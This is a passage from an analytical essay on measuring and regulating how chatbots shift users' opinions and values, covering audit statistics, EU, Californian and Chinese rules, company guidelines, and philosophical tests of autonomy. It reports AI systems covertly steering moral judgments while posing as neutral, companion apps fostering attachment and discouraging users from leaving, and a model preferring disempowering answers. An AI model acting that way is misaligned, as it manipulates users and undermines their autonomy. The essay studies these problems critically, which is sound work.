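| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,530 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 10 points | 98 | 35 |

Real audits would usually need more people than this. Some of the comparison group will use a similar chatbot. If 30% of them do, and it influences them just as much, a true 1-point effect will look like 0.7 points and each group will need 20,000 people. An auditor who tests 100 topics at the 5% level should also expect about five false alarms even if the chatbot influences nobody. A threshold strict enough to prevent these false alarms would require about 23,000 people per group.

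Even so, a large company could manage it. If a chatbot has ten million users, 9,800 is just under 0.1% of them. If only one person in ten answers surveys, the company would have to invite 98,000 people per group, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

A regulator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. With 500 people per group, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so a study could find no significant effect when the true shift was double the limit. A company that wanted to find no effect could run a small study. A safer rule would require the company to show that the shift is below the limit, with a margin of error narrow enough to be convincing.

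Slow influence is especially easy to miss. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 0.85 points on this scale. An audit with 9,800 people per group would miss an effect of that size about a third of the time.

### One user at a time

The same limit is impossible in practice to verify for a single user. Suppose Martin's daily answers have a standard deviation of 8 points even when his views haven't changed. By the same formula, detecting a 1-point shift would take about 1,000 surveys before he started using the chatbot and another 1,000 afterwards. At one survey a day, that would take more than five years, during which his views would change for other reasons and he would probably tire of the questions.

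Larger shifts are easier to detect. With the same day-to-day variation, a difference of more than about 22 points between two surveys is unlikely to be due to chance. An app could therefore tell Martin that he has moved 30 points, but not whether the chatbot caused the change.

A regulator can check compliance with a cap on the average shift, but the cap doesn't protect everyone. Suppose a chatbot moves one user in a thousand by 60 points and has no effect on the rest. The average shift is 0.06 points, and detecting it would take about 2.7 million people per group. Counting only large changes would take fewer people. If 1% of people would move that far without the chatbot and 1.1% do with it, about 163,000 per group would be enough. That is still a huge survey, and auditors would probably find these users sooner by reading complaints and reviewing alarming conversations.

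### The privacy cost

Measuring an AI's influence on individual users would require someone to keep a running record of what each of them believes. A rule meant to protect users' independence could easily create the most detailed record of their politics that anyone has held. The company could use that record to persuade them, hackers could steal it, and a government could demand it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies process data on political opinions and on religious or philosophical beliefs only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent.

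Audits of averages need much less information about individuals. Researchers can survey volunteers, separate their answers from their names and publish only group results. They can also use randomised response, in which the survey software secretly tosses a coin for each yes-or-no question. On heads it records the person's real answer, and on tails it records yes or no at random. Nobody can then tell whether a recorded "yes" is what that person thinks. The technique halves any difference between the groups' recorded answers, so the audit needs about four times as many people.

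Martin's own record of his earlier views can stay on his phone, but then a regulator can't use it to check the company.

Many chatbots also let users delete past conversations or the chatbot's stored memory of them. Deletion reduces the privacy risk and prevents the chatbot from using what it has learned to choose its next argument. But it doesn't change Martin's opinion, and it may destroy the only evidence of what the chatbot told him, so he should probably download a copy first.

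### European rules on manipulation and withdrawal

Several existing laws partly apply the three conditions, though none caps how far a person's views may move:

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | Applies since February 2025 | Openness |
| EU AI Act, disclosure that a chatbot is AI | Applies since August 2026 | Openness, about identity only |
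| GDPR, withdrawal of consent | Applies since May 2018 | Reversibility, by stopping |
| EU 14-day right of withdrawal | Applies since June 2014 | Reversibility, of the purchase |
| California's companion-chatbot law | In force, with changes enacted in September 2026 | Openness about identity, and a weak check on time spent |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | Openness about identity, and reversibility by stopping |

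The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

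The ban would not cover a chatbot that secretly changed Martin's opinion of rent control without leading him into a harmful decision. The ban is also hard to enforce when only one person is affected, because an authority would have to show what he would otherwise have decided. But it covers effects on groups too, and a randomised experiment can show that a technique changes a group's decisions.

The Act's disclosure rule is simpler. It requires chatbot and companion providers to disclose that their products aren't human, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in July 2026. An inspector can check this in a minute, but the experiments on AI labels suggest that disclosure will barely reduce persuasion.

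Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Helen tapped once to let her moral adviser use her personal data, she should be able to withdraw that consent about as easily. As with medical consent, withdrawing it doesn't make the earlier use unlawful. The rule covers her data, not her values. An adviser could comply and keep trying to change her mind using only what she typed that day, if it had another legal basis for processing that text.

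Evidence from cookie notices suggests that companies often make refusal harder than the law allows. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on UK websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements based on European law. They also found that removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A right to withdraw therefore gives people little protection unless someone inspects the controls they must use to exercise it.

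The EU's right of withdrawal lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have had to provide a clearly labelled way to cancel there. Someone who regrets subscribing to a companion app can cancel the contract, although they may have to pay for what they have used.

The 14-day cancellation period is useful against pressure to buy, but it is poorly suited to changes of opinion. If persuasion fades over months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of the effect would remain when the period ended. A subscriber persuaded by the app would also not want to cancel.

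### Break reminders in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must display a notice at least every three hours of continued use, reminding the user that it isn't human and that they should take a break. The bill requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

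A reminder every three hours may get some teenagers to go to bed, but it can't do much to limit influence, because twenty of the nine-minute political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested would fit between two reminders.

According to California Assembly's *SB 243*, a committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required a notice to all users at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law contains neither requirement. The second would have dealt much more directly with what makes a companion app hard to leave.

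California has already decided to replace the reminder. A second law, SB 1119, deletes the earlier law's duties towards known minors, according to the official summary published by CalMatters (2026). Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January after they are signed (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so the reminder may lapse at the start of 2027. The new law, which OpenAI supported, will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

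A time limit does more than a reminder because the user can't click it away, but it still limits exposure rather than how much the user's beliefs or values change. It will also be hard to learn from the first law whether these measures work. From July 2027, the law requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow, but not whether users took breaks, became dependent or changed their minds.

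### China's rules on human-like services

China has adopted the broadest set of rules. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the final text. Providers may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or make replacing social contact a goal of the service.

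The unusually specific rules on leaving require the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, and forbid it from prolonging the conversation to keep them. This would forbid an AI companion from pleading with a lonely user to stay. Users can also copy and delete their chat records, so the advice to download a copy first is practical.

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been using the service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but the full text of the rules puts it in a separate sentence that applies to all users. Providers must also show users with signs of dependence prominent pop-ups saying that the replies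 come from an AI. To detect those signs, providers have to monitor how people behave in some of their most private conversations.

The measures exempt services such as question-answering tools, work assistants and educational products if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Martin's chatbot would probably be exempt, no matter how much it changed his political views.

The measures also ban content that goes against "socialist core values" and require training data to conform to them. The Chinese government is therefore restricting companies' influence over people's values while using the same services to protect values it has chosen. This requires judging content, which the three conditions were meant to avoid. A provider could obey every rule on manipulation and exit and still be punished for letting users persuade themselves of a view the government rejects.

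The rules have been in force for less than five months, which is too short a time to show whether they reduce dependence.

### What the companies have written down

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and may appeal to emotion only where this is accurate and relevant. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles Rawls's publicity principle because it depends on whether Claude could disclose the influence, and doesn't require Claude to announce every attempt. Claude can still write a one-sided essay for a user who asks for one.

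Under the constitution, relying on Claude is fine when, for example, someone wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Reliance is a concern if the person wouldn't endorse it on reflection, or if Claude can see that it isn't in their interest. This is sensible, but it leaves open who should do the reflecting if months of conversation have changed what the person would endorse.

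OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has moved from something like a ban on influence towards a condition on it. The first version, from May 2024, told models not to try to change anyone's mind and to inform people without influencing them. The February 2025 version instead told them not to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, whether by manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

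The Model Spec also allows general political persuasion but not persuasion that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. This may be the wrong distinction. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, information about the user added much less to a chatbot's persuasive effect than filling the conversation with facts did, so a campaign could follow the rule and lose very little of that effect.

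Of the three conditions, both documents come closest to openness. Neither sets a rate limit, a displacement cap or a way to restore someone's earlier views. Both describe how models should behave but don't provide evidence of how they do. Researchers would have to repeat the study of Claude conversations on later models to find out whether the constitution makes a difference.

### Who would look, and why

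Developers are best placed to measure influence, because they have the users and the conversations, and can give different people different versions of a model. They also have the least reason to publish what they find. A study that detects no influence benefits a company little, and one that detects some could lead to lawsuits or bad press. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary.

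Badly written laws can make this worse. In California's first law, the duties that protect minors apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so an operator could avoid them by not finding out users' ages. A limit on influence that took effect only once a company knew about a shift would likewise give companies a reason not to look for shifts.

California's second law concerns child safety, not beliefs, but it has a better structure because failing to check for risks is itself a violation. From July 2027, operators must carry out and document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. They must also submit to independent audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

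The public will see little of the audit results. Earlier drafts required auditors to send every report to the state's Attorney General, who would have published an annual summary. In the final version, the Attorney General can ask for a report only for cause, and must keep it confidential.

In China, providers assess themselves and must submit a report to the provincial regulator when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Officials review the reports on paper each year and can inspect a provider that hasn't done its assessment. The required topics include training data, time spent on the service and the handling of users in crisis, but not changes in users' beliefs or values.

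The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for a serious violation and twice that if the violation harms someone's life or health. A service that earned $1 a month from each of 100,000 users would take in the larger amount in about nine days. The greater threat is that regulators can order a service to stop and that app stores must act against apps that break the rules.

Government auditors would also pose a danger, since a state that knows how its citizens' opinions respond to chatbots could use that knowledge to influence them. Dividing the work could reduce this danger. The company would randomly assign consenting users, independent researchers would choose the topics and run the surveys, and the regulator would see only group averages. The researchers should keep the topics secret until the audit is over so that the company can't make its chatbot cautious on those topics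 alone. A levy on all large developers could fund the audits, so that no company would choose or pay its own inspector.

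## Testing the three criteria together

An audit can show whether a chatbot follows the rules on influence, but not whether those rules are good. Reversibility, a rate limit and openness are each necessary if influence that lacks any one of them is never acceptable. They are sufficient together if influence that meets all three is always acceptable. We can test whether they are necessary and sufficient by applying them to particular cases, including some on which most people have a firm opinion.

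### Six cases

The answers depend on the details of each case. Suppose the mathematics tutor teaches fractions to a willing pupil, and the therapy chatbot helps a man with depression judge himself less harshly, as he asked it to. The companion app tells users that it is an AI, but not that its developers trained it to keep them coming back. The recommender shows people whatever holds their attention, and nobody chose how this would shift their politics. The political persuader tells voters who is paying for it and which side it supports, and makes only true claims.

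The sixth case is a sound moral argument. Omar sees no harm in reading his teenage daughter's diary, because she will never find out. A chatbot asks whether he would have minded at her age. He realises he would have, even if he had never known, and within ten minutes he believes that you can wrong someone who never finds out.

| Case | Reversible? | Slow? | Open? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
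| Mathematics tutor | The pupil can stop, but can't choose to unlearn | No, a rule may take minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy chatbot | Mostly, unless he comes to depend on it | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Companion that deepens attachment | Only at a painful cost | Yes | Partly | Doubtful |
| Engagement-driven recommender | Partly, since views may outlast its use | Usually | Partly | Doubtful |
| Political persuader, week before a vote | The opinion may fade, but the vote stands | No | Yes | Disputed |
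| Sound moral argument | Omar can reconsider, but can't unhear it | No | Yes | Yes |

Hardly anyone would object to the tutor or to Omar's conversation, yet both are too fast to meet the rate limit. The companion's influence is slow but more worrying. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and friendly and others cold and formal. People who talked with the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended.

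This sadness grew over the month, and faster with the warmer versions, while participants came to feel less understood by the AI. Much of the growth came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the ending. Even so, the attachment developed gradually, and the month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

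Leaving an AI companion can also hurt. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study that asked Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. They expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology, and only a beloved pet ranked higher. Even with a delete button, such an attachment may be too painful for some users to reverse.

Switching off the recommender may not undo its effect on people's attitudes. In an experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) found that switching on the algorithmic feed moved political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people already using it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. One likely reason is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep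 following after it is switched off. However, the two results come from different groups of people, who may simply have reacted differently.

People disagree about the AI persuader. Like a canvasser, it talks with voters the evening before an election, but it can reach a million of them that evening. Judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of its effect on opinion would fade within a year, but voters could not take back their votes.

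### Fast, lasting and unobjectionable

A woman who learns that her blood group is O negative changes her mind in a second and can't choose to forget it, but nobody would object to the change. Losing a skill for good can also be harmless. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS.

A defender of the three conditions could interpret reversibility as the ability to reconsider. The woman meets that condition because she would drop the belief if a second test contradicted the first. The defender could also exempt plain facts from the rate limit. But Omar's conversation changed a moral view, so slowness isn't necessary even for values.

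Openness comes closer. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* also changed moral judgments within minutes, and some of its arguments may have been as good as the one Omar heard. But it was instructed to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while pushing people's ratings in a set direction without stating that direction. This concealment is a good reason to object to the chatbot, even if it argued well.

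There are still exceptions to openness. A good tutor may ask questions without revealing where they lead, so that the pupil finds the answer alone. A crisis chatbot needn't tell a suicidal man that it is trying to keep him talking until help arrives. In both cases the influencer could explain the aim afterwards without embarrassment. So openness may be necessary only in this weaker form, at least when the influence is deliberate.

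A condition can be a sensible rule even if it isn't necessary in every case. Someone who drives at 40 on an empty road with a limit of 30 may endanger nobody, but the police can't assess every road at every moment. Regulators can't assess every conversation either. Suppose blocking a good change does 5 units of harm and blocking a bad one prevents 20. A ban on fast changes is then worthwhile if more than one in five of them would be bad. But the ban would still prevent Omar's conversation, and the people who lose good changes may not be the ones it protects.

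### Meeting all three conditions and still doing harm

An AI campaign can be slow, open and easy to reverse and still spread a falsehood. For example, a company might use a chatbot to sell a cold-prevention pill that doesn't work. The chatbot tells people who runs it and that it is trying to sell the pill. It makes one argument a week, shifts people's views by a point at a time, and stops when they ask. It also keeps their original answers so that they can compare them with their later ones.

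A defender of the three criteria might reply that the change isn't really reversible, because users don't know the fact that would make them want to go back. But then an inspector has to decide whether the pill works before deciding whether the change is reversible. Adding truthfulness as a fourth condition would be clearer.

Meeting all three criteria wouldn't prevent every problem. A companion app could truthfully tell a lonely widower that it aims to make him want more of its company, let the attachment grow slowly, and help him leave whenever he likes. He might accept because he has nobody else, and then stop looking for anyone. A bank's budgeting assistant could disclose that the bank profits from overdrafts and still lead customers, over a year, to care less about being in debt. Both companies would gain from a change that is bad for the user.

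We usually let adults accept bad bargains, and the law allows people to smoke after a warning. Perhaps meeting the three conditions and following a rule against lying are enough to make influence legal, though not enough to make it right. This is plausible for the bank's ordinary customers, but less so for the widower if the company looked for lonely people because they become attached most easily. His consent counts for little if he gave it because he was lonely.

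### When the conditions conflict

A chatbot has helped Nadia stop gambling. To keep the change reversible, it reminds her each month what she used to enjoy about betting and asks whether she still wants to stop. The reminders protect her from an influence she might come to reject, but they also tempt her to break a commitment she made herself.

Nadia could ask the chatbot to stop the reminders. But if any user can do that at any time, a manipulative companion app can persuade its users to stop theirs. One compromise is to let Nadia choose the schedule before the programme starts and have an outside adviser, such as a counsellor, handle later changes. This would weaken her protection somewhat, which seems reasonable when the influence supports an aim she already had.

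Leaving a companion app can create a different conflict. Reversibility seems to require that the app stop as soon as a user asks, but a sudden end may be more painful than a few weeks of shorter conversations. During those weeks the app would still be influencing the user, now towards managing without it. The app should offer a gradual ending only if the user can refuse it with one tap, because otherwise the company could use the offer to keep people from leaving.

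Openness about how an AI has changed a user's views can also change those views again. Suppose a chatbot app tells Martin that his support for rent control has risen by 12 points. He might return to his old view because he dislikes having been moved by a chatbot, whatever he thinks of its arguments. If the app adds that most users moved the same way, he might feel more comfortable keeping his new view. The disclosure is meant to help him judge the chatbot's influence, but it also influences him, so the company should test its effects.

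### Asking the person afterwards

Kanwal and Tran include a test of reflective endorsement, meaning approval of a change, and of how it came about, after the person has thought it over. Their constraint is:

*D*(τ; θ) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ is the person's preferences at the end, and *D* is their dissatisfaction when they look back. *D* is high if they think some readily available alternative would have been better. The rule allows dissatisfaction up to ε.

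This test would accept Omar's fast conversation, as long as he stood by his conclusion. Its main weakness is the changed-judge objection.

Someone also has to choose when to ask people whether they approve. The study of Claude conversations found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, but some people who acted on such conversations later regretted it. An immediate rating is therefore a poor substitute for a judgment made after reflection. Kanwal and Tran mention that a rule could require approval over a period instead of at one moment.

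The conditions for reflection are another choice. Theorists often imagine a calm, fully informed person with plenty of time, but Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge at more emotional times. Choosing which state counts therefore favours some preferences over others. Developers can't simply hand this choice to AI. *Who's in Charge?* found that a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

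### Checking the facts

Kanwal and Tran's test of epistemic integrity would stop the pill company. It requires that an AI system not be expected to increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences:

E[*e*(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ *e*(bₜ)

Here bₜ is a belief at step *t*, *e* measures how wrong it is, and E is the expected value. The rule applies to every belief that helps form the person's preferences. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring error with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability someone gives and the actual outcome. If a customer's confidence that the useless pill works rises from 20% to 60%, the error rises from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.6² = 0.36.

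The test applies only to facts, not to moral disagreements. That is useful for a regulator who wants to avoid choosing people's values, but it means the test can't protect the lonely widower, who may have no false beliefs about his companion.

The formula also compares a person with their own past rather than with what would have happened without the AI system. Martin's chatbot may therefore appear to break the rule if he picks up an error from the news, and it passes if it keeps him from discovering an error he already had. A comparison group would fix both problems.

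Inspectors would have to check people's conclusions as well as the claims they heard, since a one-sided selection of true facts could leave Martin with a worse forecast of what rent control would do to rents. To check his forecast, someone has to judge what the best forecast is. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited, as it often is in the political disputes where people most want protection.

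### Asking how the value arose

Philosophers who study autonomy often ask how a person came to hold a value. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, discusses three conditions that John Christman had proposed for saying that a person is autonomous in having a desire:

- The person didn't resist the desire's development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had.
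- The lack of resistance didn't depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- The reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

This separates the person's opinion of the process from their opinion of the result. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) notes that he might love being able to play the piano but hate his teacher's methods. Martin could similarly be glad that he supports rent control and still object to the flattery that won him over.

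People often don't notice the process influencing them. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment with AI writing assistants that were biased for or against social media. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their opinion, and 30% when it didn't. A judge would have to guess how the others would have reacted if they had noticed. Christman admits that such hypothetical tests are a problem, because accidental factors could change the answer.

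Mele argued that even a good history isn't enough. Suppose an addiction specialist deliberately becomes addicted to heroin for research, then decides the experiment is too dangerous but can't stop. She no longer controls the desire she chose to develop.

She may seem to lack only reversibility, but Weimer (2009) argues in *Beyond History* that being unable to give up a value doesn't always threaten autonomy. Martin Luther reportedly declared that he could do no other, and a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, yet their values still seem to be their own.

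Weimer then imagines a second addicted researcher who could give up heroin if she decided to, but whose addiction keeps her from ever considering it rationally. In his view, people need to be able to recognise when new evidence calls for rethinking a value, rethink it rationally, and act on their conclusion. We would doubt Luther's autonomy if he couldn't take in proof that a translator had forged the passages his views relied on.

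This seems a better requirement for AI than restoring the old value. Omar can meet it, but a companion app user who can no longer seriously consider leaving cannot. However, someone has to decide which evidence should make a person think again, which is fairly easy with a forged Bible passage and much harder with an argument about tenants' rights.

Mele has since concentrated on histories that rule out responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes a kind person who receives a ruthless killer's values overnight, without consenting, and acts on them the next morning. He argues that this person isn't morally responsible for acting on them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, by contrast, held that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits the rest of their psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way". On a similar view of influence, the changed Bob's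 belief in conspiracy theories would be as much his own as his earlier scepticism.

Mele's requirement is negative, which could make it easier to enforce. An inspector would look for a sudden, radical change that the person hadn't agreed to, and wouldn't have to prove that every other value had a good history. The requirement would cover Armstrong's ten-minute brainwashing, but not a companion app that changed someone over several months.

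All these historical tests, like Ammann's test of self-determination, require knowing how a change happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same problem for developers, who have to understand why people's moral judgments have shifted before they can decide whether an AI system should follow the new judgments or discount them.

### Stricter conditions for stronger influence

A mistake about fractions usually matters less than a mistake about whether to leave a marriage. Kanwal and Tran argue that "alignment requirements should scale with system influence", with stronger guarantees for systems that persist, personalise or influence people a lot. They don't specify levels, but a graded design might look like this:

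| Influence | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Slight, or limited to plain facts | Mathematics tutor | Accurate answers and disclosure of any sponsor |
| Argues one side of a contested question | Political persuader | Notice of the aim and sponsor, easy refusal, checks on its claims |
| Works for months on someone's outlook or attachments | Therapy chatbot, companion app | The same, plus renewed consent, regular reviews, a displacement cap and independent audits |
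| Can overturn core values quickly | Armstrong's ten-minute conversation | Supervised trials with volunteers only |

Omar's conversation would face light conditions, because it changed one judgment without changing the rest of his outlook. Buijsman and colleagues give a reason to set the strictest conditions on influence over values. People can often regain a lost skill, perhaps just by working without the AI system, but changed values are harder to detect and repair.

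Influence can rate high on strength, duration or closeness to core values without rating high on the other two. If regulators averaged the three ratings, a ten-minute conversation that ended someone's faith might be assigned a middle level because it was so short. Using the highest rating to set the level is safer.

Regulators would also have to measure strength directly, because duration doesn't predict it well. In their weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the small effect of hidden persuasion was building up. In a separate test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it positively. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. The same product can therefore belong at different levels, depending on what people use it for.

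A more extreme design does not always have more influence. Kirk and colleagues found that people became most attached to moderately warm versions of their model, and that the warmest versions put people off. A rule that became stricter as companions became warmer would therefore put the heaviest burden on the wrong products, and could push companies towards the level of warmth that creates the most attachment.

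The most serious objection is that grading penalises success. A therapy chatbot that helps patients see their whole lives differently would face stricter rules than one that changes nobody. Companies might make their products less effective to avoid those rules, and patients who can't afford a human therapist would lose the most. Grading by closeness to core values has a similar flaw, because it would protect a racist's deepest convictions more than his taste in music.

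Medicine offers a partial answer. Heart surgery is regulated more strictly than sticking plasters, but the rules require evidence and skill and don't limit how much the operation can do. Regulators could likewise raise the displacement cap for a therapy chatbot if trials showed that its patients did better. Trials can measure relapses and days off work, but not whether a patient who now cares less about his parents' approval has better values than before. A regulator would have to judge that before allowing the chatbot to change him so much.
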